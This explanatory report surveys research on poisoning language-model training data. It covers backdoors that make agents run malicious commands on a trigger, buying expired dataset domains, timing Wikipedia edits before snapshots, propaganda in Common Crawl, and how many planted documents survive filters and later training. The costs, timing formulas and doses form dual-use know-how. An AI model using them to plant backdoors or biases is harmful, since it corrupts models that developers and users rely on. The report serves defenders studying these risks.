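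The backdoor survived the clean training. One trigger was a file path containing a company's name, which could occur naturally on that company's computers. In the largest model, at 4 billion parameters, this trigger produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7 percent of test requests. The rate was 51.9 percent for a model less than half that size and 13.1 percent for the smallest. A strange string of symbols, which an attacker would have to place where the agent reads it, worked for only 10.5 percent of requests in the largest model.

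Counting an attack as successful if it works once in 32 attempts favours the attacker, but it is reasonable for an agent that many people use many times a day. The researchers added the poisoned documents directly to the training data, so they didn't test whether a curation pipeline would have removed them. The backdoor grew stronger with model size in this experiment, but far larger models may behave differently.

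Documents that stated the rule in prose worked much better than example conversations in which an assistant followed it. With the file-path trigger, attacks using the conversations succeeded on only 3.2 percent of requests to the largest model. This makes filtering training data harder, because a false sentence in a technical note is harder to spot than a staged conversation. Hu and colleagues think it is more practical to check an agent's commands before they run, since the attack does no damage until the agent executes one.

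## Planting text in archives that train language models

Hu and colleagues added their poisoned documents to the training data themselves. An outsider can't do that, and has to put the text where a dataset's makers will collect it. The table lists the main ways to do this.

| Route | What the attacker needs | Why it works |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a website | A domain and some pages | Crawlers copy pages without checking who wrote them |
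| Comment on other people's sites | An open comment form | Crawlers store comments as part of the page |
| Buy a lapsed web address | The registration fee | A dataset still lists the address as a source |
| Edit Wikipedia just before a snapshot | An account and a good guess at the time | The snapshot keeps edits that volunteers later undo |
| Upload code to a code host | An account | Developers train models on strangers' public projects |

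Advertisers can put text on thousands of sites, but Graf and colleagues found that the main content of automatically placed ads doesn't appear in the plain text that crawlers save for archives.

Before 2023, researchers had written hundreds of papers on poisoning, but most assumed that the attacker could change the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two attacks an outsider could use to do this and what they would cost.

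### Buying web addresses that a dataset still lists

Some datasets are too large, or legally too risky, to distribute directly. Their makers instead publish a list of web addresses, and each user downloads the contents separately. LAION-400M, for example, lists about 400 million images with a caption for each. The image at an address may change after the makers list it, so someone who downloads it a year later may get a different one. Carlini and colleagues use the term "split-view poisoning" for attacks that exploit this difference.

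The simplest method is to buy domains after their owners let the registrations lapse. The attacker can then serve any image at the addresses on the list. The captions are part of the list, so the attacker can't change them, but can choose domains whose captions suit the attack.

Carlini and colleagues checked the domains in ten datasets and ranked the expired ones by how many images an attacker could control per dollar. At 2023 prices, $60 would have been enough to control 0.01 percent of either LAION-400M (about 41,000 images) or COYO-700M, a similar dataset.

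Older datasets are easier to poison because more of their domains have lapsed, but new ones are vulnerable too. On the day COYO-700M was released, an attacker with $1,000 could have bought the domains behind 0.1 percent of its images. Some domains had lapsed during the nearly one year its makers spent collecting the data.

The attack works only on people who download the images after the attacker has bought the domains. The researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests to see whether anyone was still downloading the images. In six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

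The researchers also searched for domains that had changed hands and now served different images, which could be a sign that someone had already tried this attack. In one dataset they found a single match, a domain owned by a speculator who was showing advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M, but they checked only a few thousand of its roughly 4 million domains with altered images.

All ten datasets consist of images, so the $60 price doesn't apply to text archives. Common Crawl and Wikipedia publish copies of the text itself, and buying a domain doesn't change a copy that already exists. To poison these archives, an attacker has to plant the text before the copy is made.

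### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

Wikipedia asks developers not to crawl the live site and offers them regular snapshots instead. When Carlini and colleagues studied it, Wikipedia copied the English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month. A false statement that is in an article when the snapshot is made stays in that snapshot, even if a volunteer removes it from the live article a minute later. Carlini and colleagues call an attack that exploits this "frontrunning", because the false text is copied before volunteers remove it.

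The attacker needs to know when Wikipedia will copy a particular article. Several programs work through the articles in a fixed order, which takes nearly a day, and Wikipedia publishes the time they start. Their speed changes little from one snapshot to the next, so the last snapshot gives a good estimate:

predicted time = start of this snapshot + (time the article was copied last time − start of the last snapshot)

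If the programs that copy Wikipedia reached an article 5 hours and 10 minutes after starting last time, they will probably take about as long this time. Wikipedia doesn't publish the copying time for each article, but the researchers worked it out by checking which edits had made it into the snapshot. They estimated that an attacker could time an edit to within about an hour. Around 32 percent of the edits that volunteers undid had stayed up for longer than that.

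The attacker has to edit an article shortly before it is copied into the snapshot, so that volunteers have little time to undo the change first. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker with the best timing could poison 6.5 percent of English Wikipedia's articles.

That figure depends on several assumptions. The researchers ignored bans and limits on how fast one person can edit, both of which would stop anyone trying to edit millions of articles in a day. They also picked the best timing with hindsight. But they allowed only one attempt per article and used cautious estimates of the copying times. They also assumed that volunteers would undo a planted edit as quickly as they had undone past edits, whereas a subtle false claim might last much longer. The 6.5 percent is better understood as the odds of success for a single well-timed edit, about 1 in 15, than as the share of Wikipedia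 that someone could corrupt.

Of 35 editions studied in other languages, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, and the median estimate of an attacker's odds was 8.2 percent. Smaller editions take less time to copy, so attackers can predict the timing more easily.

Wikipedia also makes up much less of the training data than it used to. It supplied more than 75 percent of the words used to train BERT in 2018. Its share of Dolma 3 is so small that poisoning 6.5 percent of Wikipedia articles would affect about 4 documents per 100,000 in the dataset. That could still be enough for some attacks. Graf and colleagues cite an experiment that used 250 documents to plant a backdoor.

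### What the defences cost

Dataset makers can prevent split-view poisoning by publishing a cryptographic hash of each image, which is a short code computed from the file. The user's software recomputes the code after downloading the image and discards the image if the codes don't match. An attacker can't produce a different image with the same code.

Harmless changes also alter the code, and websites often resize and recompress images. Carlini and colleagues tested this on a dataset of 3.3 million images from 2018. In 2023, 2.9 million of the images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original codes. Requiring exact matches would therefore discard more than 60 percent of the images still available. A looser kind of code tolerates small changes, but attackers can craft images to fool it.

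By the 2024 version of the paper, six of the datasets had added hashes, and the most popular downloading program had an option to check them. But checking was voluntary, and the makers of LAION-400M kept it that way because many users would rather have more data. Three large datasets released after the researchers' first warning had no hashes. Publishing hashes also doesn't guarantee that anyone will use them. Two older datasets of faces already had hashes, but nearly all the programs people used to download those datasets ignored them.

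Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order to prevent frontrunning. Volunteers took about 2.5 hours on average to undo a bad edit, so the researchers calculated that spreading the copying randomly over 24 hours would protect about 90 percent of articles from a randomly timed edit. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot back for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors made in that time. This would cut vandalism in the snapshot to about a fifth, but someone would have to decide which editors to trust, developers would get slightly older text, and, as with random ordering, edits that nobody noticed would remain.

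Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness. Carlini and colleagues don't report that it changed the snapshots.

These defences don't work for Common Crawl. It has no original version of a page to compare with, no volunteers who correct pages, and no way to tell a malicious change from an ordinary update. One suggestion is to trust a claim only if it appears on many different websites, but an attacker who owns many websites can post the claim on all of them.

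### How Pravda pages got into Common Crawl

The Pravda network, also known as Portal Kombat, is a group of hundreds of sites that pose as independent news outlets and have spread pro-Kremlin content since 2014, according to DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025). DFRLab is the Digital Forensic Research Lab of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank. ISD, a research group that studies disinformation, says the sites mostly republish posts from pro-Russian Telegram channels and articles from Russian state media. DFRLab has counted more than 3.7 million of these articles.

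DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline*, an April 2026 audit of Common Crawl, found that the archive held 37 pages from the Pravda network's main English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

Despite the sharp increase, the total is small. Common Crawl collected 2.29 billion pages in November 2025. Even if that crawl had included all 40,000 Pravda pages, they would have made up about 17 of every million pages. DFRLab acknowledges that the number is "paltry" by comparison, but predicts that the pages "will almost certainly skew" future models' answers about Russian foreign policy. It didn't test this prediction, which is most plausible for subjects that few other sites cover and for languages with little training data.

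The figure of 40,000 is also only a rough count. Common Crawl explained in July 2026 that its crawler returns less and less often to pages that don't change, so no single crawl includes every page Common Crawl holds from a site. Adding crawls together can count the same page twice, and DFRLab doesn't say how it handled repeats. But this couldn't explain a jump from 37 to 40,000.

### Why some pages are stored and others aren't

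Part of the explanation is that the Pravda site is easy to crawl because it has a sitemap, a list of its pages that crawlers can work through. But according to a post in the mailing-list discussion *Which percentage of the web is contained in common crawl?*, Common Crawl's crawler follows only some of the links in sitemaps, and only for "important" domains.

Common Crawl decides what to fetch using two measures of a domain's importance, both based on links. Harmonic centrality is higher for a domain that is only a few links away from many others, and PageRank is higher for one that well-linked sites link to. DFRLab thinks the crawler began collecting more Pravda pages because the domain had risen in importance.

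Neither measure accounts for why someone added a link. An article that links to a Pravda page to debunk it may therefore help the site as much as one that cites it approvingly. Wikipedia editors have also cited Pravda sites as sources, so the network's false claims can also reach a model through Wikipedia articles.

The way a page loads also affects whether its text is archived. Common Crawl saves the code that a website first sends but doesn't run JavaScript, which many modern sites use to load their text. DFRLab compared the Pravda site with Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms whose websites spread state media content. Many Glassbridge pages load their articles with JavaScript, so Common Crawl had stored the pages without the articles. It had stored press releases on the same sites in full because they didn't need JavaScript. Nothing suggests that Glassbridge's designers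 were thinking about crawlers.

Reputable publishers are increasingly blocking crawlers. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets* (2025) warns that uneven blocking by news sites may skew training data towards low-quality or polarised content. A propaganda site that allows all crawlers then makes up a larger share of the text that remains.

### Whether training data is "already compromised"

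DFRLab concluded that training data "has already been compromised". Its evidence comes from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model that was pre-trained but not trained to hold conversations. The researchers gave the model the opening sentence of an article and looked at how it continued the text. If the model reproduced the rest almost word for word, the article must have been in its training data.

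The model reproduced a January 2023 article from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, which repeated a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times that year. It also reproduced a press release about a Chinese state television documentary.

These results show that state propaganda was in Meta's training data, but not that anyone planted it there. RT publishes openly for human readers, and any developer who collects news from the web will probably pick up some of its articles. The text also may not have come from Common Crawl, since other sites may have carried it. The Chinese press release also appeared on PR Newswire, a mainstream distribution service. And a model that can complete an article doesn't necessarily repeat the article's claims when someone asks about the subject.

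The test gave a different result for Doppelgänger, a Russian operation that ran a fake news site called Reliable Russian News. Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of the site's pages during 2023, but DFRLab couldn't get the model to reproduce any of the text it tried. DFRLab takes this as a sign that Meta's filters may keep out material that Common Crawl has stored. The pages could also have been in the training data without the test detecting them, because models are much more likely to memorise text they have seen many times.

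Nobody has measured how text from the Pravda network affects a model trained on it. Most of that text is newer than Llama's training data, which ends in December 2023. Testing a newer model won't fully settle the question, because the network copies most of its text from elsewhere. A model that completes a Pravda article may have learned the words from RT or Telegram.

An earlier scan of Common Crawl, reported in Brandizzi's *The Digital Poisoners*, produced far higher numbers. Brandizzi searched for 306 domains linked to the Pravda network and found nearly 2 million documents from 2024. Most of them probably came from ordinary newspapers, because "pravda" means "truth" in several Slavic languages and is a common newspaper name. Two-thirds of the documents were in Ukrainian or Slovak, and Ukraine and Slovakia both have well-known news outlets called Pravda. The scan also found thousands of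 documents from 2013, before the network began publishing. Brandizzi classified only about 2.68 percent of the documents as hardcore propaganda.

The same mistake would explain another of Brandizzi's findings. In Nemotron, a dataset that Nvidia sorted by quality, the supposed propaganda made up 30 documents per million in the high-quality part and 2 per million in the low-quality part. Real journalism mistaken for propaganda ought to score well, but Brandizzi saw the difference as a failure of the filters.

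### Planted text that reached a finished dataset

The clearest case of planted text reaching a training dataset involves people who object to AI crawlers. Some run tarpits, which trap a crawler in an endless series of generated pages. Others serve crawlers text and code that look normal but contain deliberate errors. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched Common Crawl for pages from eight such sources that people had disclosed on Reddit.

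Three of the eight got a total of 564 different documents into the archive in the first half of 2026. The other five failed for reasons similar to those in the DFRLab audit. For example, one blocked AI crawlers and another loaded its text in the browser.

The researchers then searched FineWeb, a public training dataset made from Common Crawl. They checked 443 million documents from two 2025 crawls that had captured 36 pages from a tarpit called Nepenthes, and found one of the 36. The page was nonsense about the Red Sox and the population of Las Vegas, and a single page like that is very unlikely to affect a model. But its timestamp matched the Common Crawl copy to the second, which shows that text from a stranger's website can pass through Common Crawl into a finished dataset.

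FineWeb's filters probably removed most of the other pages, but not for being nonsense. Zhang and colleagues recreated another tarpit's page format and filled it with generated text. The filters kept 91.9 percent of these pages, but only 16.4 percent when the paragraphs didn't end in full stops.

The result for computer code is more worrying. Poison Fountain, a service that generates faulty material for crawlers, produced code with errors in about two-thirds of the samples that the researchers checked by hand. A standard set of code filters kept 93.6 percent of its output, compared with 95.0 percent of real GitHub code, because the filters check whether code is well formed and the faulty code was. Those filters work on files from code hosts, so someone would first have to upload the faulty code to one.

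### Chatbots that find propaganda by searching

Much of the alarm about the Pravda network comes from tests of chatbots. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's claims about a third of the time. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so they can repeat a page without having trained on it. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* nevertheless presents the repetition as an effect of training.

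Later studies suggest that propaganda reaches AI answers mostly through web search rather than training. For *LLM grooming, measured* (2026), Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies collected 18,263 answers from four AI assistants during Latvia's parliamentary election. Of the answers to questions in Russian, 34.6 percent cited sources that a hostile state owned or influenced, compared with 4.0 percent for questions in Latvian. Only 1 percent of those citations were to the Pravda network, and most of the rest were to open Russian state media and institutions. The researchers attribute the differences mainly to how the assistants choose their sources. ISD also found that popular models rarely cite the network.

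GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports a much higher figure, with Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeating contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70 percent of 128 answers. GDI, which tracks disinformation, deliberately asked about subjects with little or no mainstream coverage, where a search finds few other sources, so the figure describes the worst case rather than ordinary use.

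A company can block a site from its chatbot's search results in a day, but removing text that a model has already learned is much harder. DFRLab argues that it requires retraining the model. Common Crawl also doesn't edit its archive files after publishing them. It leaves unwanted pages out of later crawls and hides them from its search tools, but anyone who has already downloaded the files still has the pages.

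### Removing propaganda before training

A developer can leave out suspect sites before training starts. The Latvian company Tilde did this for TildeOpen, a model for 34 European languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes removing web domains that appear on official lists of banned propaganda outlets. The researchers still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining Russian text, so they sorted that text by topic and removed every group whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT issues. This removed about 5 percent of the Russian documents. It must also have removed honest reporting and history on the same subjects, but the researchers don't say how much.

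A list of bad domains misses propaganda on sites that nobody would ban. In *SWARM*, Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026) tested such a list on hand-labelled search results, and it missed most of the documents that supported Russian propaganda. A language model that read the documents did better, with an F1 of 0.73, but smaller models often misclassified articles about a propaganda claim as endorsing it. A developer who filtered training data with one of these smaller models would also remove some articles that debunk propaganda.

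## How much planted text it takes to change a model

Filters miss some planted text, so a developer also needs to know how much can get through before a model's behaviour changes. Researchers study this by adding known amounts of planted text to the training data of fairly small models. The amount needed has ranged from a few dozen examples to hundreds of thousands of documents, depending largely on what the attacker wants the model to do.

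*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) separates an attack's efficiency from its persistence. Efficiency relates the attack's success to the amount of data the attacker has to poison. Persistence is how well the effect survives further training or a defence. The distinction matters because some experiments test a model before its training is complete.

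### Share of the data or number of documents

Researchers state the amount of planted text either as a share of the training data or as a number of documents. They usually measure the share in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes. For any one model, it is easy to convert one figure into the other. But developers train larger models on more text, so an attack that needs a fixed share of the data would take more documents against a larger model, while an attack that needs a fixed number of documents would not.

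A common rule of thumb is to train a model on 20 tokens of text for each parameter, one of the adjustable numbers inside the model. By this rule, a model with 600 million parameters needs 12 billion tokens and one with 13 billion parameters needs 260 billion. If an attacker has to poison 0.1 percent of the tokens, using documents of about 1,700 tokens each, the smaller model takes about 7,000 documents and the larger one about 153,000, so larger models are harder to poison. If the attacker instead needs a fixed number of documents, larger models are no harder to poison. They may even be easier targets, because their developers collect text from more places where someone could plant it.

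Early work measured planted text as a share of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) poisoned 0.1 percent of the training data of models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters. They trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, so neither the share nor the amount of planted text varied between models, and the experiment couldn't show which of the two mattered.

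### The experiment with 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, separated the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training data. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed at random into the training data. They trained every size on 20 tokens per parameter, and the two smaller sizes also on half and twice that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

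Researchers planted a simple backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger and write normally otherwise. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. Zhang and colleagues had used the same kind of backdoor in 2024 and suggested that a publisher could put the trigger on its web pages to stop chatbots from giving useful answers based on them.

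To measure success, Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 test passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict. A perplexity of 100 means roughly that the average token had a 1 percent chance of coming next. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was noticeably worse at that point.

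The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents but failed with 100. With 250, perplexity rose by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 percent for the 13-billion-parameter one, so the larger model was just as vulnerable even though the poisoned share of its data was about 20 times smaller. The backdoor also appeared at a similar stage of training across model sizes.

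This is strong evidence that the number of planted documents matters more than their share of the training data, at least for this backdoor and in this range. But 13 billion parameters is small for a current model, and developers now train on trillions of tokens. The experiment also measured the models straight after pre-training.

### Other backdoors and the effect of clean data

The same researchers tested a second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German after a trigger. To save money, they took a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and continued training it on data that was 0.1 to 5 percent poisoned. The backdoor's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model processed.

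Poisoned examples were less effective when they were bunched together. A model learns from examples in batches and adjusts its parameters after each batch. When every example in a batch was poisoned, the backdoor needed about four batches, or roughly 4,100 examples, to work well. The researchers suspect that the number of adjustments matters as well as the number of poisoned examples. An attacker's documents would normally be scattered through the data, so each one should have more effect.

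They found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, the later training on a smaller set of examples. Here the backdoor made Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. A formula fitted to the results shows how little the clean data mattered:

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

In this formula, n is the total number of examples and β is the number of poisoned ones. To reach an 80 percent success rate, an attacker would need about 30 poisoned examples out of 1,000, or about 34 out of 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the results as well.

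The developer's training settings can matter more than the amount of clean data. In a test on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number of poisoned examples needed for the German backdoor rose from 20 to 90 when the researchers lowered the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes after each batch.

Adding clean data can strengthen a backdoor. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuned two small models on requests for the names of birds. In the poisoned examples, a user with a particular name got outdated bird names from an 1838 book. After training on 600 of these examples alone, the models answered unrelated questions from that user in a 19th-century style at most 10 percent of the time. When the researchers added 20,000 clean examples, in which other users got current bird names, the rate rose to 72 percent for one model and 77 percent for the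 other.

The clean examples probably helped the models link the old-fashioned answers to the user's name rather than to questions about birds. The attack still required a minimum number of poisoned examples. With 100 instead of 600, and the same total amount of data, the rate was only 7.7 percent. Clarke and colleagues studied fine-tuning on narrow tasks, so the effect may be weaker or absent when a developer trains a model on the whole web. But the finding means that a developer who tests a suspicious set of examples by itself could wrongly conclude that the set is harmless.

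### Planting a preference between brands

Many people who might plant text on the web want to change what a model tells everyone about a product or a political dispute, and that kind of attack has no trigger. Graf and colleagues tested this with three pairs of competitors: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 60 short questions with answers that favoured the first company. They planted 40 of these in the training data, repeating them to reach the required amount, and kept the other 20 for testing.

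For each test question, the researchers compared two answers that were identical except that the company names were swapped. They recorded how often the model gave a higher probability to the answer that favoured the attacker's chosen company. A model with no preference would score about 50 percent. This method can detect a small bias, but the researchers didn't ask the models to write their own answers, so a score of 70 percent doesn't mean that a chatbot would recommend Citroën 70 percent of the time.

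The largest model had 1.3 billion parameters and scored 52.5 percent without poisoning. Planting text that made up 0.001 percent of the tokens raised the score by 11.2 percentage points, and 0.1 percent raised it by 19.0. After the researchers trained the models on clean example answers, a step known as instruction tuning, only 2.3 to 3.3 points of the shift remained in the largest model. With the most planted text, the smallest model, which had 65 million parameters, kept about 40 percent of the shift, while the largest kept about 14 percent.

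The planted text came in three versions, some easier to spot than others. The basic version labelled each question and answer as a conversation between a user and an assistant, which a filter could easily search for. The second used the labels "Q" and "A", and the third had no labels. At the highest dose, all three shifted the largest model by 18 to 19 points before instruction tuning. Afterwards, the two labelled versions still had an effect of more than 2 points, while the unlabelled one had none. In the larger models, the text that was hardest to spot therefore had the least lasting effect, although a gap of 2 points may be partly chance because there were so few test questions.

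Graf and colleagues stated their doses as shares, but their results also fit the idea that the amount of planted text matters more than the share. They used about 40 training tokens per parameter, so it is possible to estimate how many planted tokens each model processed. The table orders the results for the two lower doses by that estimate.

| Planted tokens (approximate) | Model size (parameters) | Share of training tokens | Shift before instruction tuning (points) |
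|---|---|---|---|
| 26,000 | 65 million | 0.001% | 3.0 |
| 60,000 | 150 million | 0.001% | 4.7 |
| 104,000 | 260 million | 0.001% | 6.5 |
| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | 9.5 |
| 284,000 | 709 million | 0.001% | 11.1 |
| 520,000 | 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 11.2 |
| 600,000 | 150 million | 0.01% | 16.0 |
| 1.0 million | 260 million | 0.01% | 15.1 |
| 2.8 million | 709 million | 0.01% | 17.6 |
| 5.2 million | 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 18.7 |

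The shift grows fairly steadily with the number of planted tokens, whatever the size of the model. For example, 260,000 planted tokens had nearly the same effect on the smallest model as 284,000 had on a model 11 times larger, although they made up a ten times higher share of the smaller model's training data. The effect levels off at around 20 points, and even the highest share, 0.1 percent, didn't increase it much further.

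### Why 250 documents isn't a general threshold

The 250 documents that caused gibberish output contained about 420,000 tokens in total, close to the 520,000 that shifted the 1.3-billion-parameter model's brand preference by 11 points. But the brand text consisted of much shorter passages, probably around 10,000 of them. Even the number of documents is therefore an unreliable measure unless the documents are similar in length.

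The two attacks also had different goals. A rare trigger appears almost nowhere else in the training data, so nothing contradicts the planted documents. Many ordinary web pages discuss Boeing and Airbus, and those pages also influence the model. This may be why the same amount of planted text completely changed a model's output in one case and only shifted its preferences in the other.

The figure of 250 is easy to misapply. Common Crawl holds far more than 250 pages from the Pravda network, but those pages are ordinary articles without a trigger, so the gibberish experiment provides little evidence about their effect. Graf and colleagues use 250 as a target when they estimate how many web pages an attacker would have to comment on. That is reasonable for a simple backdoor, but their experiments suggest that it would be too low to create a lasting preference.

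A harder backdoor also needs more text. Hu and colleagues tested their backdoor for agents after all of the later training. It never worked in five runs with 250 documents, using models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. With 2,500 documents, the trigger made of unusual symbols worked at least once in 32 attempts for 1.4 percent of requests to the largest model. With roughly 500,000 documents, it did so for 20 percent of requests.

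Neither way of stating the dose explains all of these results. With 50,000 documents, the attack succeeded on 0.6 percent of requests to the smallest model, 20.8 percent of those to the middle one and 0.8 percent of those to the largest. Chance may explain much of the difference, because each figure comes from a single run, and three runs of the largest model at the highest dose ranged from 3.8 to 20 percent.

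An attacker may also want to make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how poisoning affected a model's ability to predict clean text. Here a higher perplexity means a worse model, and the relative increase roughly followed a power law:

relative increase in perplexity ≈ C × (poisoned share)^a

C and a are numbers fitted to the results. A law like this has no threshold below which poisoning is harmless, though the damage from a tiny share may be too small to notice. Halder and colleagues proved that under fairly standard assumptions a should be 2, so halving the poisoned share would cut the damage to a quarter. In their experiments, a wasn't a whole number, and it changed with model size and training length. The poisoned share is a natural measure for this kind of damage, but a result from one model doesn't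 carry over directly to another.

None of these experiments measured medical misinformation separately. The closest example is the Pfizer and Moderna pair, where the planted text made claims about side effects and protection against new variants. Graf and colleagues averaged the results over all three pairs, so it isn't clear whether the vaccine claims were more or less effective than the claims about cars and aircraft.

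### What survives later training

The training that follows pre-training may remove a planted behaviour. Zhang and colleagues tested four attacks after putting their models through the usual later stages. Three of the attacks had effects that survived:

| Planted behaviour | Result after later training, with 0.1% of tokens poisoned |
|---|---|
| Producing gibberish after a trigger | Worked on up to 100 percent of prompts |
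| Repeating the user's prompt after a trigger, which could reveal private text | In models with more than 1 billion parameters, revealed more than a hand-written attack on clean models |
| Preferring one product or false statement over another, without a trigger | Models remained consistently biased |
| Complying with harmful requests after a trigger | No measurable increase in unsafe answers |

The gibberish backdoor still worked when the researchers poisoned only 0.001 percent of the tokens, or about a million. They didn't reduce the amount of poisoned text for the other three attacks. Their models may also have been too weak to learn the fourth behaviour properly, since the models often produced incoherent text when the trigger was present.

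The fourth attack failed, whereas backdoors survived safety training in a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues. The researchers planted those backdoors by fine-tuning a finished model on a large amount of malicious data, which an outsider who can only post text on the web can't do.

Later training is most likely to remove a behaviour if it teaches the model to do the opposite. Souly and colleagues tested this on their German backdoor by training the poisoned models to answer German questions in English. About 100 examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30 percent in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 2,000 examples brought it close to zero in Pythia. But the researchers knew which behaviour to remove. A developer who doesn't know about a backdoor is unlikely to choose examples that counter it, unless it involves an obvious danger such as harmful requests.

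Further training unrelated to the planted behaviour may leave it intact or even make it appear more often. In Hu and colleagues' largest model, the file-path backdoor worked on 30 percent of requests after pre-training. That rose to 92 percent after the model learned from clean examples how to act as an agent, and stayed there through two more stages of training. The clean examples taught the model to run commands but did not correct the false rule about which command to use.

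Studies disagree about whether planted preferences last. Zhang and colleagues found that they did in models of up to 7 billion parameters, while Graf and colleagues found that instruction tuning removed most of the effect, especially in their larger models. The two teams used different data at both stages of training, and neither experiment shows which difference explains the conflicting results.

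Experiments on commercial-scale models would help, but few outside researchers can afford them. Zhang and colleagues suggested that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs and check which ones survive. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on an open multilingual model, describes a small test of this kind. The developers put 50 harmless conversations into the pre-training data, each twice, to find out whether the behaviour would last through realistic later training. They also published the conversations, so anyone can test the finished model for their effects.

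## How defenders estimate the supply of attack material

Most poisoning experiments begin with the planted text already in the training data. To judge the risk from outsiders, a defender also needs to know how hard it would be to get the text there. The estimate should cover how much material exists, how much money and effort it takes to obtain or place, how much of it reaches the target, and what attackers would use instead. Substitutes matter because cutting off a source of text achieves little if attackers can easily replace it.

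### How HalfLife follows a comment into a dataset

Graf and colleagues developed a method called HalfLife to estimate the inclusion probability, the chance that a piece of planted text ends up in the finished training data. They applied it to comments that an attacker posts on other people's websites:

inclusion probability = P(page takes comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

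Each probability covers only the pages that passed the stage before it.

The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 crawl and found signs of comment software on 3.4 percent. Because posting on real websites could have harmed the owners and users, they worked on stored copies of the pages, replacing the existing comments with planted questions and answers that averaged 37.5 words. Then they ran the program that Dolma 3's developers used to extract a page's main text and discard menus and other clutter. It kept 71.9 percent of the planted comments.

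Filtering removed far more pages. Only 28.8 percent of the remaining pages passed rules on blocked addresses, length, symbols and repetition. Of those, 40.4 percent passed the tests for English, and 47.1 percent of the English pages passed the quality check. That left 5.5 percent of the pages that entered filtering, and removing duplicates made no difference.

The three stages together give 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13 percent. The paper's introduction gives 0.15 percent without explaining the difference, but the published measurements yield 0.13 percent.

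Graf and colleagues note that 0.13 percent is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3. The comparison assumes that the attacker comments on every page that allows it, which would mean about 73 million pages in a crawl the size of October 2026's. Also, the 0.13 percent is a share of the raw crawl, while Wikipedia's figure is a share of a finished dataset. The comparison shows that attackers have many places to plant text, but not how much of a dataset they could poison.

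### How many comments an attacker would need

Defenders can estimate how many pages an attacker would need to try by dividing the number of documents the attacker wants in the dataset by the inclusion probability. An attacker who wants 250 documents included, the number that planted a gibberish backdoor in the experiment by Souly and colleagues, would need to try about 190,000 pages.

Almost 97 percent of pages taken at random don't take comments, and software can check for a comment form before trying to post. If only pages that take comments count, the inclusion probability is 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4 percent, and the attacker needs about 6,300 comments. This is the same attack as one on 190,000 random pages, because about 6,300 of those pages take comments. The smaller figure is the better estimate of how much comment spam a defender should expect.

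Both figures depend on conditions that Graf and colleagues couldn't test. They identified comment software from a page's stored code, which doesn't show whether the site has spam filters or human moderators, so they acknowledge that they may have overestimated how many pages an attacker could use. They tried automated posting only on their own installations of the blogging software WordPress, which they had set to allow anonymous comments, and it worked every time. In a separate sample of pages with comment software, 85 percent used WordPress, but only 23 percent of the whole sample let visitors comment without creating an account.

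The method also leaves out timing. Every page in the sample was already in a crawl, whereas a new comment has to stay online until the crawler returns. Common Crawl doesn't collect every page every month, so a moderator may have weeks to delete the comment.

The choice of filters matters even more. Zhang and colleagues, who traced tarpit pages into FineWeb, also ran ordinary, unfiltered Common Crawl pages through copies of three public pipelines. The pipeline for C4, an older dataset, kept 15.3 percent of the pages. The FineWeb pipeline kept 8.7 percent, and the DCLM-baseline pipeline, which relies on a strict quality classifier, kept 0.2 percent.

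The same researchers tested text from Poison Fountain, the service that generates faulty material for crawlers. C4's pipeline kept 50.8 percent of it, FineWeb's kept 13.0 percent, and DCLM-baseline's kept 0.1 percent. Most of the rejected text failed a rule requiring a majority of words to contain a letter. That rule rejects genuine technical documentation even more often.

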